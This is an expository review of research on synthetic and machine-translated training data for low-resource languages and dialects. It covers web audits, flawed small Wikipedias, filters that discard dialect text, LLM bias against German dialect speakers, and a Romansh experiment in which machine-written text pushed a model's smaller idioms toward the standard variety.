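Speech recognition needs recordings matched with transcripts, which are even scarcer than text. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, generated both by machine. The researchers, from the organisations Dimagi and CLEAR Global, worked in three steps:

1. A language model wrote simple sentences of 5 to 15 words. Half of the 34 themes came from the United Nations' development goals and half from common topics in a standard set of test sentences.
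2. A speech synthesis model read the sentences aloud.
3. The researchers trained a recognition model on various mixtures of human and synthetic recordings.

Linguists who spoke the languages rated 1,200 of the sentences in each of ten languages. In eight of the ten, the average score for readability and naturalness was above 5 out of 7. The team then made more than 2,500 hours of synthetic speech in Hausa, Chichewa and Dholuo.

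In Hausa, a model trained on 250 hours of human speech and 250 hours of synthetic speech matched one trained on 500 hours of human speech. The best results came from 579 hours of human speech plus 450 to 993 hours of synthetic speech. In Chichewa, training on twice as much synthetic as human speech reduced the word error rate by about 6.5 percent in relative terms, for example from 40 errors per 100 words to about 37. Results for Dholuo improved on some test recordings but not others.

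The speech synthesis models had learned from recordings of men reading the Bible, so every synthetic voice was male. The sentences were short and grammatical, with none of the interruptions of a conversation. Five hundred hours of such speech may contain less variation in accent than a few hours recorded in several markets. DeRenzi and colleagues present the method as a complement to human recordings, and it worked as one in Hausa, where the human half of the data could still supply accents and ways of speaking that the synthetic half lacked.

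### The case for generating data

Without synthetic data, many languages would have no usable model. Africa has more than 2,300 languages, and most have neither working speech recognition nor speech synthesis. DeRenzi and colleagues estimate that recording human speech costs at least $100 to $150 an hour, or $50,000 to $75,000 for 500 hours in a single language. Synthetic speech costs less than 1 percent as much, excluding fixed costs such as building the synthesis model.

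Text models involve a similar trade-off. Devine and colleagues describe their student models for Bashkir, Māori and Mongolian as the first general conversational models of their size in those languages. Small models can also run on local computers, so a clinic or school doesn't have to send its users' words to a foreign company.

A Bashkir speaker who has no assistant in Bashkir will probably use one in Russian, so even a model that writes only standard Bashkir gives the language a new use, which Haugen called elaboration. It also extends the standard into another area of life where dialects are absent, as happened with Swabian. Whether dialect speakers gain or lose depends on what they would otherwise have used and on whether a later model adds their variety.

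The case for synthetic data is strongest for languages that a large model writes passably and a small one does not. Much of the new data in those languages is also likely to carry the large model's habits. The case is weaker for languages with very little data or with much more. A teacher model can't produce useful data in a language it does not know, and Devine and colleagues give the example of Kalamang, which has almost no presence online. Their method brought little or no improvement in languages with more data, such as Bengali and Telugu.

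### Machine translation on the older web

Machine translation was filling the web with text in smaller languages well before chatbots existed. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, taken from web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020. Each sentence had a translation elsewhere in the collection.

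The researchers looked for machine translation by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. People often translate a page into one other language, but few would pay to have a trivial article translated into eight. In the ten languages with the most data, a translated sentence appeared in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 in the ten with the least. Estimated translation quality fell from 74.5 points for sentences in two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. The researchers measured quality only for translations between large languages such as English, German and Chinese.

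The subject matter also changed with the number of translations. Linguists classified 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5 percent of those translated into only one other language, but 40.1 percent of those in eight or more languages. Many came from articles that took little effort or expertise to write, such as tips for new boat owners or advice on deciding to be happy. Thompson and colleagues suspect that publishers wrote these in English and had them machine-translated in bulk to earn advertising revenue. A model that learned a smaller language from such pages would also learn a good deal of self-help advice originally written in English.

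In the collection, 57.1 percent of the translated sentences appeared in three or more languages, but this is not a share of the whole web. The researchers could compare their collection with all web text for only the 54 languages with the most data, out of 90. LASER, the tool that matched the translations, also gave machine translations higher scores than human ones, so the collection may contain too many machine translations. The study is good evidence that machine translation made up a large part of the web in many smaller languages by 2020, but it does not give a reliable percentage for any one of them.

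### Newer audits of web text

Measuring how much has been added since then is harder. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates the share of pages with AI-generated or AI-edited text in Common Crawl, the public archive from which developers take much of their web data. This share was 2.2 percentage points lower among bilingual pages than among English-only pages in February 2023, and 12.7 points lower in August 2026. AI text may therefore be accumulating faster in English than in some other parts of the web. But the detector's accuracy varied by language, and the researchers had calibrated it in only some languages, using older generators. They caution that their overall figure for non-English pages does not describe any individual language.

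Audits of single languages are more informative. One covers Slovak, which has five million speakers and a moderate amount of data. For *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent search the 26.5 million Slovak documents in FineWeb2 for systematic faults, and a native speaker then labelled samples of what it found. The largest fault was a machine-generated content farm, a network of sites that publish worthless pages in bulk. Its 1.4 million documents made up 5.3 percent of the Slovak collection and 12.3 percent of the collection's words. The farm was almost absent before 2022, but it accounted for 38.7 percent of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023.

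The native speaker judged about three-quarters of the sampled farm pages to be defective. In a second, smaller farm that the agent had also reported as machine-translated, the speaker found only one defective page among 14. Those pages were in Slovak and at least somewhat useful. Machine translation into Slovak may now be good enough that a reader looking for faulty text no longer objects to it, and such a reader would not notice narrowing either.

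Real text is hard to find in Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) checked 100 random examples from each available corpus. In one corpus of more than 8.7 million supposed pairs of Lombard and English sentences, 99 percent of the sample was unusable. In another, of 1.6 million Lombard texts, only 12 percent of the sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages, including Romansh.

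Signoroni and Rychlý also sorted the Lombard text by spelling system, which largely follows the division between Western and Eastern varieties. Western spellings dominated almost everywhere. Eastern spellings made up at most 17 percent of every corpus except CulturaX, where they accounted for 98 percent of the sample. But 93 percent of that sample was boilerplate, nearly all of it short, bot-written Wikipedia entries about towns and railway stations. By a count of varieties alone, CulturaX would look like the best source of Eastern Lombard, but a model trained on it would mostly learn to reproduce these entries.

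### Small Wikipedias

Wikipedia supplies a large share of the text in many languages. Volunteers run each language edition separately, and anyone can add an article, including people who do not speak the language.

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had learned Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia around 2021. The language has some 57,000 speakers, and the edition had about 1,500 articles from hundreds of contributors. According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), Wehr deleted almost all of the articles, most of which bore little resemblance to how Greenlanders write.

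The problem kept returning as translation tools improved. In September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which decides on opening and closing language editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. In its decision, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the committee noted that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Machine-made text had come first from experimental Greenlandic machine translators and later from tools such as Google Translate, and it was often nonsense. The committee judged that the site could harm the language and moved any remaining content to an incubator for future use.

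Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that they estimated 40 to 60 percent of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures are approximate because they don't come from a random sample. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages.

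Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, ran automatic filters on every Wikipedia edition except English to remove characters in the wrong script, duplicate articles and near-duplicates. The filters removed 29 percent of all documents but only 12 percent of the characters, because much of the removed material was short. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60 percent of its documents as exact duplicates, many of which contained only the word for "reference". The edition in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, lost 80 percent of its 6.1 million articles, most of them near-identical pages created by bots.

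Models trained on the filtered text largely matched or outperformed those trained on all of it, so developers lose little by removing such pages. Machine-translated articles are harder to remove because a fluent one uses the right script and doesn't duplicate other text in its language. Tatariya and colleagues note that detecting translationese in Wikipedia, particularly in low-resource languages, still requires people to read the text.

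Some small languages have good Wikipedias. Tatariya and colleagues placed 113 of the languages with the least data in their best quality group, and they suspect dedicated moderators are the reason. MIT Technology Review describes the Wikipedia in Inari Saami, which a few hundred people speak in northern Finland, as one such success. Fluent speakers copy-edit its articles, and local schools use them in lessons.

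That edition drew on a revival already under way. Its organisers had opened a "language nest", a kindergarten where staff speak only Inari Saami, and it produced about 40 new speakers in its first decade. As National Geographic's *How do you save a language from extinction?* recounts, Marja-Liisa Olthuis then developed a training programme for adults, because the children needed teachers and people to talk to outside the nest. When someone posted a poor translation on the Wikipedia, others could recognise and correct it. Greenlandic has many times more speakers, but almost none of them edited its Wikipedia.

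Most of the damage in these editions consists of errors rather than narrowed norms. But the errors take up space in a small body of text, and a translation system trained on the articles may repeat them.

### How language filters treat dialect

Developers filter web text before training on it, starting with language identification. A small classifier uses the sequences of letters in a document to assign it a language label and a confidence score. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier with 1,880 labels. If a variety has no label, its text is either discarded or filed under another language.

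The developers then set a minimum confidence for each language. Penedo and colleagues calculated it from the scores of all documents with that label:

minimum = median − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

Suppose that most documents under one label are in the standard language, with a median score of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Because these documents are so numerous, their scores set the minimum for all text under that label, which is then 0.80. A page in a regional dialect that scores 0.70 is discarded, even though the classifier identified its language correctly.

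In Swahili, the filtering threshold that produced the best model removed almost 65 percent of the documents. Penedo and colleagues chose the formula after training models in nine languages and comparing their benchmark scores. They could not repeat these tests for the more than 1,000 languages in the collection, so they ask users who know a language to review its filtering.

Closely related languages are especially hard to tell apart automatically. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for language identification, gives the sentence *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak. Mistaking a smaller language for its larger relative is one of the most frequent errors in web collections. Dialects usually share even more sentences with their standard languages. *What Language is This?* (2026) notes that classifiers trained on carefully edited text often do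 badly on informal writing such as social media posts. In many languages, informal writing is where people use dialect.

Part of this problem is technical and has technical remedies. The method in *What Language is This?* raised accuracy from 0.53 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect, in distinguishing closely related language varieties. Developers could also keep documents whose language is uncertain in a separate file, instead of deleting them, so that speakers can examine them.

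### Quality filters and fluent machine text

Documents that pass language identification usually go through a quality filter. Simple rules remove pages that repeat the same words or have too few lines ending in punctuation. Some developers also measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a particular language model to predict. Low perplexity means the text resembles the model's training data.

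The text used to train that model then determines which writing counts as good. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, explains that a filter based on English Wikipedia mainly keeps Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal style. It warns that language identification and perplexity filtering together remove minority dialects and low-resource languages. A recipe in Gulf Arabic dialect or a joke in Swiss German may be excellent but hard for such a model to predict.

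In a small language, the text that developers use as a standard for filtering data may itself be partly machine-made. Developers commonly treat Wikipedia as a sample of good writing, and some train language classifiers on it. If a language's Wikipedia consists largely of bot entries and uncorrected translations, a filter based on it would favour similar text over what speakers write to each other.

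Machine text often has the features that filters select for, namely regular spelling, complete sentences and common words. The Slovak content farm had passed all of FineWeb2's filters, and Šuppa and colleagues found that 86.6 percent of it would also have passed stricter settings. In BhashaKritika, the quality classifiers marked only 3.4 percent of the machine-written text as poor, but that text may have been good. The Slovak result is more worrying because a native speaker examined samples from the farm and found most of them defective.

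These cases show that each kind of mistake happens, but not how often both happen in the same language. To find out, a developer could run a mix of known dialect writing and known machine output through a filter and compare how much of each gets through.

### Language models as graders

Some developers now have a large language model score documents for quality or educational value, and use the scores to decide what to keep. The model can take meaning into account, so it might recognise a good story in an unfamiliar spelling, but it might also reproduce people's prejudices about dialect.

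In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They took 50 Wikipedia articles in each variety, had GPT-4o translate them into standard German, and asked a native speaker to correct the translations. They then showed each model a dialect passage attributed to one imaginary writer and the standard version attributed to another.

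In one task, the models assigned adjectives such as "educated" or "sloppy" to the two writers. In the other, they recommended, for example, which writer should visit a job stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. The bias score ran from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no preference and 1 meant that the model's choices always matched the stereotype of dialect speakers.

GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating dialect writers with a lack of education. In the recommendation task it scored 0.91 on the same trait, so it followed the stereotype in more than 95% of decisions. Across all models and traits, 117 of 120 results in the recommendation task differed significantly from zero. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones in the same family. Stating outright that a person wrote in dialect generally increased the bias.

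To test whether the models were mistaking dialect for bad spelling, Bui and colleagues altered about half the words in the standard texts, for example by deleting letters or swapping in other words. For every trait except friendliness, the models were more biased against the dialect passages than against these altered ones, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the result.

The experiment was not designed to test graders of training data. The models had to choose between two writers, while a grader usually scores one text at a time. The standard passages had also begun as machine translations, so some of the preference may have been for machine-polished prose. That can't explain the bias in the trials where the models saw only a label such as "writes in Bavarian".

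Still, rating a page's educational value is similar to judging whether its writing seems educated, which is what these models did. If a grading model also associates dialect with a lack of education, it will mark down a Bavarian article on geology and keep the standard German version of the same facts. Larger models, which developers would naturally choose as graders, might do this more consistently than small ones. A developer can easily check for this by having the grader score matched pairs of dialect and standard texts before it sorts the whole collection.

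## What happens to dialects when a model writes the training text

A biased filter removes dialect text that people have written, but a model can also do damage by writing new text in the wrong variety, which developers then use to train other models. Vamvas and colleagues measured this effect in a 2026 experiment with the six written varieties of Romansh. When they trained a translation model on machine-written Romansh, the model got better at Rumantsch Grischun, the constructed standard, and much worse at the three smallest idioms. When they kept the Romansh authentic and had the machine write the German instead, the model improved in all six varieties.

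### Asking a model for Sutsilvan

The experiment needed a test that could distinguish the varieties. For their 2025 benchmark, Vamvas and colleagues hired native speakers to translate the same German passages into every variety without AI tools. An automatic classifier recognised the intended variety in most of these translations, so a system that writes the wrong variety should lose points.

The translations into Romansh were scored with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference translation. A correct translation that uses different words loses points, so BLEU is unreliable for a single sentence. It works better for comparing systems over hundreds of passages.

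When the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for Sutsilvan, its output scored 10.0 against the Sutsilvan references and 27.2 against those in Rumantsch Grischun. Its Surmiran output was also closer to Rumantsch Grischun than to Surmiran, and its Puter output was about as close to neighbouring Vallader as to Puter. On the half of the benchmark reserved for final results, the gap for Sutsilvan was smaller but still wide, with scores of 10.6 and 22.0.

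Newer models did better, but neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote good Sutsilvan. Gemini 3 Pro scored 17.3 against the Sutsilvan references and 16.4 against the standard ones, so its output was slightly closer to Sutsilvan. Gemini 3.7 Flash's output was still slightly closer to the standard.

Scores varied far less between Romansh varieties when the translation was out of Romansh than when it was into Romansh. When Gemini 2.5 Flash translated into German, its score for the weakest variety was about three-quarters of its score for the strongest. When it translated into Romansh, the ratio was only about a quarter. Vamvas and colleagues call this gap translation asymmetry, meaning that a model can translate from a variety that it cannot reliably write.

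### One teacher and two kinds of training data

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the teacher model in the experiment. The student was NLLB, a much smaller open translation model from Meta. The researchers built two kinds of synthetic training data:

- **Machine-written Romansh.** They took German text, half from news and half from other web pages, and had Gemini translate it into each of the six varieties. In another version, the German text came from debates in the European Parliament.
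- **Machine-written German.** They collected 140 million words of authentic Romansh from newspapers, broadcasts, schoolbooks, plays and web pages, and had Gemini translate it into German.

The finished training sets were similar in size. Each also contained the same authentic translations, such as laws, press releases, parallel schoolbooks and dictionary entries. The researchers trained a baseline student on these translations alone. Every student learned to translate in both directions, with a label indicating which variety to write.

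The teacher, the student and the amount of data stayed nearly constant, so the main difference was which side of each sentence pair the machine had written. The European Parliament version, included to check the effect of subject matter, gave almost the same results for writing Romansh as news and web text did, so the choice of German texts mattered little.

### Gains for the standard and losses for the small idioms

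The table gives BLEU scores for translation from German into Romansh. The column for machine-written Romansh uses the news and web version.

| Variety | Share of Romansh speakers | Teacher (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Student, authentic translations only | Student, plus machine-written Romansh | Student, plus authentic Romansh with machine-written German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumantsch Grischun | nobody's natural speech | 40.3 | 35.9 | 41.4 | 48.1 |
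| Sursilvan | 50% | 28.0 | 29.4 | 30.4 | 44.3 |
| Vallader | 20% | 27.3 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 44.3 |
| Puter | 12% | 22.0 | 31.0 | 24.6 | 44.8 |
| Surmiran | 10% | 16.9 | 25.3 | 18.5 | 42.3 |
| Sutsilvan | 3% | 10.6 | 29.2 | 12.1 | 40.6 |

Training on machine-written Romansh raised scores most for the standard variety, which nobody speaks at home. Scores also rose for the two largest idioms, which have about 70 percent of speakers, but fell for the three smaller idioms, which have about 25 percent. Sutsilvan, one of those three, lost more than half its score.

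A developer who tested Romansh on the study's second benchmark, BOUQuET, alone could easily miss the losses. BOUQuET covers Romansh only in Rumantsch Grischun, where the student's score rose from 27.9 to 29.7, so the synthetic data would appear to have worked.

The student trained on machine-written Romansh also scored close to its teacher in every variety, one to three points above it, which explains most of the pattern. In Rumantsch Grischun and Vallader, the teacher was better than the baseline student trained on authentic translations, so imitating it helped. In Puter, Surmiran and Sutsilvan, the teacher was much worse than the baseline, and the student that imitated it missed what it could have learned from authentic translations.

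If this pattern holds for other teachers, a better teacher would do less harm. Gemini 3 Pro scored 34.7 in Puter and 27.1 in Surmiran, both higher than the baseline student. But it scored only 17.3 in Sutsilvan, the smallest idiom, far below the baseline's 29.2, so the student would probably still get worse there. Nobody has run the experiment with Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher.

The student model also reproduced its teacher's confusion between varieties of Romansh. When the researchers asked for Sutsilvan, the student trained only on authentic translations scored 29.2 against the Sutsilvan references and 11.1 against those in the standard variety, Rumantsch Grischun. After training on machine-written Romansh, it scored 12.1 and 19.6. The second score rose, whereas a general loss of accuracy should have lowered both, so the student's "Sutsilvan" had narrowed towards Rumantsch Grischun.

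The same machine-written text improved translation from Romansh into German. The researchers judged these translations with COMET, a neural network that scores how well a translation matches a reference in meaning. For Sutsilvan, the score rose from 80.2 to 89.8, close to the 90.8 of the student trained on authentic Romansh. Training on flawed Sutsilvan text can therefore help a model understand the idiom while making the model worse at writing in it.

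### Errors and labels in the machine-written Romansh

The researchers checked the synthetic text against dictionaries for each idiom to find out what was wrong with it. In authentic Sutsilvan text, 88.5 percent of the words appeared in a Sutsilvan dictionary, compared with less than 59 percent in the text Gemini had written as Sutsilvan. Some of the words missing from the dictionary belonged to other varieties, but others may have been names or made-up words, so the text probably contained errors as well as standard forms.

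An automatic variety classifier identified only 17 percent of the samples requested in Sutsilvan as Sutsilvan, and fewer than half of those requested in Puter as Puter. It identified nearly all the samples requested in Rumantsch Grischun as that variety.

Before training the student, the researchers used this classifier to relabel all the machine-written Romansh. A passage Gemini wrote when asked for Sutsilvan could therefore enter the training set labelled as Rumantsch Grischun. The relabelling itself may have caused some of the losses by moving text from the small idioms to the standard.

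The amounts of data make that explanation unlikely on its own. After relabelling, the set with machine-written Romansh still had more words labelled as each of the three small idioms than the set with authentic Romansh. For Surmiran, it had 17.8 million words against 6.7 million, yet the student trained on it scored 18.5, compared with 42.3 for the student trained on the authentic set. Rumantsch Grischun also made up a larger share of the set with authentic Romansh. The students trained on machine-written Romansh did worse despite having more text in each small idiom, so the problem was probably the quality of that text.

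Mistaken labels could still have contributed. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas, 2026) reports that the classifier averaged 97 percent accuracy on the kinds of text it was trained for. On journalists' notes, which it was not trained on, it correctly identified only 63 percent of the Puter samples and often labelled the rest as Rumantsch Grischun. Model and colleagues tested it on human writing but not on machine output.

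The classifier relies mainly on short letter sequences. For Sutsilvan, the most informative ones include *àn*, *ù* and *eing*. It might therefore label a standard sentence with a few Sutsilvan spellings as Sutsilvan, and a student model would then learn that this mixture was Sutsilvan.

Relabelling probably prevented greater harm, because without it every standard-language sentence that Gemini generated as "Sutsilvan" would have kept that incorrect label. To measure the effect of relabelling, researchers would have to train another student model on the original labels.

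### Ratings by native speakers

BLEU might penalise a good translation merely for using different words, so the researchers also had seventeen native speakers rate translations without knowing which system had produced them. The raters scored each passage from 0 to 6 for fluency and were instructed to deduct points for mixing idioms. A Vallader text with many Puter forms could earn 2 at most, and a text entirely in Puter earned 0.

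The speakers compared translations by humans, Gemini 3 Pro and two student models trained on authentic Romansh. For one of the student models, Gemini had used dictionary entries to write the German training text, but the entries made little difference. Averaged across the varieties, speakers found the student model trained without the dictionary help more fluent than Gemini 3 Pro in 63 percent of comparisons and less fluent in 15 percent. That student model came closest to human quality in Vallader. Gemini's fluency ratings were lowest in Sutsilvan.

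Speakers also preferred the student's accuracy, though they agreed with one another much less about accuracy than about fluency. Their ratings support the method that worked. Speakers did not rate the students trained on machine-written Romansh, so the evidence that this training harmed the small idioms comes from automatic scores. That harm is hard to dismiss as a quirk of BLEU, because scores against the wrong references rose.

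### Why a dialect is harder to write than to read

Vamvas and colleagues offer three speculative explanations for why models translate from Romansh better than into it. One is that a model may transfer knowledge from related languages more easily when reading. A model that knows Italian and other Romance languages can guess the meaning of many Romansh words, but to write one correctly, it has to know the form that speakers of a particular idiom use.

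The second explanation, which they consider especially important for Romansh, is standardisation. German has a dominant written standard, so a request to write German usually leaves little doubt about which spelling and grammar to use. A request for Romansh could mean any of six written forms, and a model trained on a mixture of them has to avoid mixing them in its output.

A third factor is how models divide words into tokens. A token vocabulary contains whole words and long pieces for languages with a lot of data, but a rare dialect word may break into several small fragments. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, illustrate this with the word "tokenization". A widely used model splits the English word into two tokens and its Irish equivalent, *ionchomharthú*, into five. A model that writes a word in more pieces has to make more choices, and at each one it can slip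 into a more common form.

The generation method may have added to the problem. The researchers had Gemini choose the most probable next token at every step, which favours common forms. They left to future work whether random sampling, which sometimes picks less probable tokens, would preserve more of the small idioms.

### Arabic dialects

Arabic provides a test with far more speakers. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) compared a range of language models on 16 varieties, including Modern Standard Arabic. Most models produced good English from dialect and good standard Arabic from English, but only some could write dialect.

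Naming the dialect made a large difference. The table gives BLEU scores for GPT-4.1-mini when the prompt asked for "Arabic" and when it named the dialect.

| Target variety | "Arabic" | Named dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Moroccan | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Omani | 21.0 | 18.6 |

Developers who request "Arabic" training text will mostly get Modern Standard Arabic. Naming a dialect in the prompt takes little effort and often works, though less well for Tunisian than for Egyptian. Omani output scored lower when the prompt named the dialect, possibly because the Omani reference texts are already close to what the model writes by default.

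The team also judged 100 translations into Egyptian Arabic from each of four models, giving separate scores out of 100 for accuracy and for how well the text followed the dialect:

| Model | Accuracy | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Jais-2-70B | 94.6 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Command R | 93.4 | 86.8 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 93.0 | 36.4 |

EuroLLM's translations conveyed the meaning almost as accurately as the other models' did, but much of its output was not in Egyptian Arabic. A developer who checked only for accuracy would have accepted it. Jon and colleagues found that COMET, the automatic measure used for German output in the Romansh experiment, mostly gave higher scores to standard Arabic than to dialect, so developers who used it to pick the best synthetic translations would tend to discard the dialect ones.

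These results show that a model can write a dialect well. Jais, which its developers trained on substantial amounts of dialect text, nearly reached the maximum. The study's main weakness is that some models may have seen the test sentences during training. Egyptian Arabic is also an easier case than most. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) describes Cairo's variety as the most prestigious Arabic dialect, while Egyptians stereotype Sa'idi, spoken in the south, as rural and uneducated. A model that writes fluent Cairene could pass a test of "Egyptian" without being able to write Sa'idi.

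Models also make mistakes when reading dialects. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), a set of exam-style questions in several dialects, found that 19 models performed substantially worse in dialect than in standard Arabic or English. Telling a model which dialect it was reading did not consistently help. Translating from dialect into a larger language is safer than translating into dialect, but the translation can still contain misunderstandings.

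Evidence from other languages is more limited. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* (2025) notes the same asymmetry between standard Korean and its dialects. When researchers asked ChatGPT to discuss food in three Vietnamese dialects and three varieties of Mandarin, it represented them inconsistently, but conversation on a single topic is a weaker test than a scored benchmark.

*ViDia2Std* (Ta, Dinh and Nguyen, 2026) reports that language systems often do worse on Vietnamese dialects than on the standard language, especially on dialects from central and southern Vietnam. Earlier attempts to convert dialect into the standard relied on synthetic data and left out the southern dialects. Ta and colleagues instead collected sentences from all 63 provinces and had people write the standard versions.

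### South Tyrolean German and Kurdish

A variety can also disappear from training data because nobody requests it. About 300,000 people in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, use local German dialects in daily life and often in text messages. The dialects have no code of their own in the international list of languages, so catalogues of language data file them under Bavarian, which has some 15 million speakers. Platzgummer and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to measure whether a model can write South Tyrolean. A developer who generated "Bavarian" text might include no distinctively South Tyrolean words and have no way to notice.

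Speakers of German dialects may have little use for machine-written dialect. In a survey of 327 speakers in several countries, respondents prioritised technology that understands dialect over technology that produces it, and speech over text. One local project trained a speech recogniser to turn South Tyrolean speech into written standard German, reducing its word error rate from 56 to 12 percent. The machine writes in the larger language, as it did in the better Romansh method. Platzgummer and colleagues consider the danger to the dialects remote for now.

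They are more worried about Kurdish, a group of varieties with more than 40 million speakers in several countries. Google and Microsoft offer translation for Central and Northern Kurdish but not for Southern Kurdish, Laki, Zazaki or Hawrami. Developers might adapt Central Kurdish material for Southern Kurdish speakers as a shortcut. Online, some of those speakers might then move towards Central Kurdish, while others might switch to Persian or Arabic.

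This is only a prediction, but it describes a danger that the Romansh experiment did not cover. In that experiment, Gemini wrote the wrong variety by mistake, whereas developers could choose to give speakers of one Kurdish variety text in another. Even a perfect translation model would not prevent that.

### Prestige or quantity of text

Prestige drift is the gradual loss of dialect forms to a more prestigious variety. Zaghouani says it happens because models train mostly on prestigious varieties and fall back on the most frequent forms unless something constrains them. The change in any one round of machine editing may be too small to notice, but the losses add up. If each round replaced 10 percent of the remaining dialect forms, fewer than half would be left after seven rounds.

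Zaghouani connects this to a "generator-eraser paradox", in which a model can speed up work on a dialect by drafting dictionary entries or example sentences, but the learned patterns that make it fluent also pull its drafts towards the standard. The Romansh study is evidence for the first step of prestige drift, since one round of generation and training moved the student model's Sutsilvan towards the standard. It did not test whether more rounds would move it further.

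For Romansh, quantity of text and similarity between varieties explain the errors better than prestige does. Rumantsch Grischun is the official standard but not the speech of an elite, and its main advantage here is that it dominates Romansh web text. Gemini's Puter output resembled Vallader, a neighbouring idiom with more speakers, rather than the official standard.

In Arabic, the two explanations are hard to separate because the standard has both more prestige and more written text. If quantity is the cause, adding authentic text should fix much of the problem, as it did for Romansh. If models have also learned to associate dialect with ignorance, as the experiments with German dialects suggest, they might avoid dialect even when they can write it well.

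### Standard language ideology as an interpretation

Smith, Fleisig and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language*, argue that AI systems carry forward the belief in one correct form of a language. Their position paper concentrates on English and leaves other languages to future work. It lists five problems:

1. Systems write the standard by default, which reinforces the idea that it is the correct way to communicate.
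2. People who write in other varieties get worse answers, and may switch to the standard to get better ones.
3. When systems do write those varieties, they may produce a stereotype of them.
4. Even an accurate imitation can be appropriation, or can help outsiders pose as members of a community.
5. Preventing systems from writing those varieties denies speakers a service and contributes to erasure.

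The list helps interpret harms but does not measure how common they are. For the first problem, Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Replies to prompts in Standard American English contained 22 percent fewer of that variety's characteristic features. The reduction was 28 percent for British English and more than 84 percent for each of the other eight varieties, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English.

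That result shows a strong default, but the default could come from the quantity of training data rather than a judgment about correctness. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) sets out a test that compares how far a model's replies adapt to prestigious varieties with how far they adapt to stigmatised ones. If a model standardised all informal writing to the same degree, prestige would not be the explanation.

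The third and fifth problems conflict, and Smith and colleagues see no clearly right way for popular systems to behave. A system that attempts Sutsilvan may produce something its speakers do not recognise, while one that refuses leaves them with German or Rumantsch Grischun. The dilemma is less severe for training data, because a developer can teach a model to write Sutsilvan without using text written by another model.

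### Choosing which language the machine writes

Based on the Romansh results, a practical rule for developers is to use authentic text in the smaller variety and have the machine write the larger language. The machine's mistakes then fall mostly in the German text. Translating Romansh into German was also cheaper, with the basic version costing about $315 in Gemini fees, compared with $500 for translating the German news and web text into Romansh.

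A limit on the total share of synthetic data would not account for this difference. Zaghouani suggests that large projects might cap synthetic content at, for example, 20 percent. In both Romansh training sets, more than 90 percent of the words were in sentence pairs with one machine-written side, so this cap would have ruled out both the method that worked and the one that failed. A more useful cap would count only text that a machine wrote in the smaller variety.

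Machine-written dialect is less risky when a model only has to understand dialect, because the synthetic text can serve as input while the output stays in the standard language. *Dialect-Robust Speech Language Models with Synthetic Pseudo-Dialect Augmentation* (2026) applies this approach to speech. A model turns standard sentences into imitation dialect, a synthetic voice reads them aloud, and the speech model learns to translate the result. The voice sounds non-native, but the dialect words and grammar still help the model handle dialect. This fits the Romansh finding that flawed Sutsilvan improved translation into German.

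When developers need machine-written dialect, closer control can reduce the drift. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes a process in which a model proposes rules for turning Standard American English into a dialect, native linguists check them, and the model then applies only explicit rules. Its developers designed it to stop models from reverting to the standard. For Syrian, Moroccan and Saudi Arabic, Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, improved a model by training it further on dialect text and then using a dialect-aware method to choose among several candidate translations.

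The main drawback of the Romansh method is that it needs authentic text written by people, though not necessarily an enormous amount. The better training set had only 4.4 million words of Sutsilvan, some of them from dictionaries, alongside much more text in the other varieties. Romansh has a newspaper, a public broadcaster and schoolbooks in every idiom. Laki has no comparable institutions, and Platzgummer and colleagues put its parallel text at under a million words. Developers working on a variety like Laki may have to begin by recording and transcribing its speakers, because there is too little writing for a machine to translate.

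## Measuring how much of a dialect synthetic data preserves

Vamvas and colleagues could see the damage to the smaller Romansh idioms because they had human translations into every variety. Developers without such translations need other ways to estimate how much of a dialect their synthetic text preserves. They can count distinct words, count known dialect forms, or compare how often each of several competing forms appears in human and machine-generated text. Text that has lost the dialect can still score well on most of these measures.

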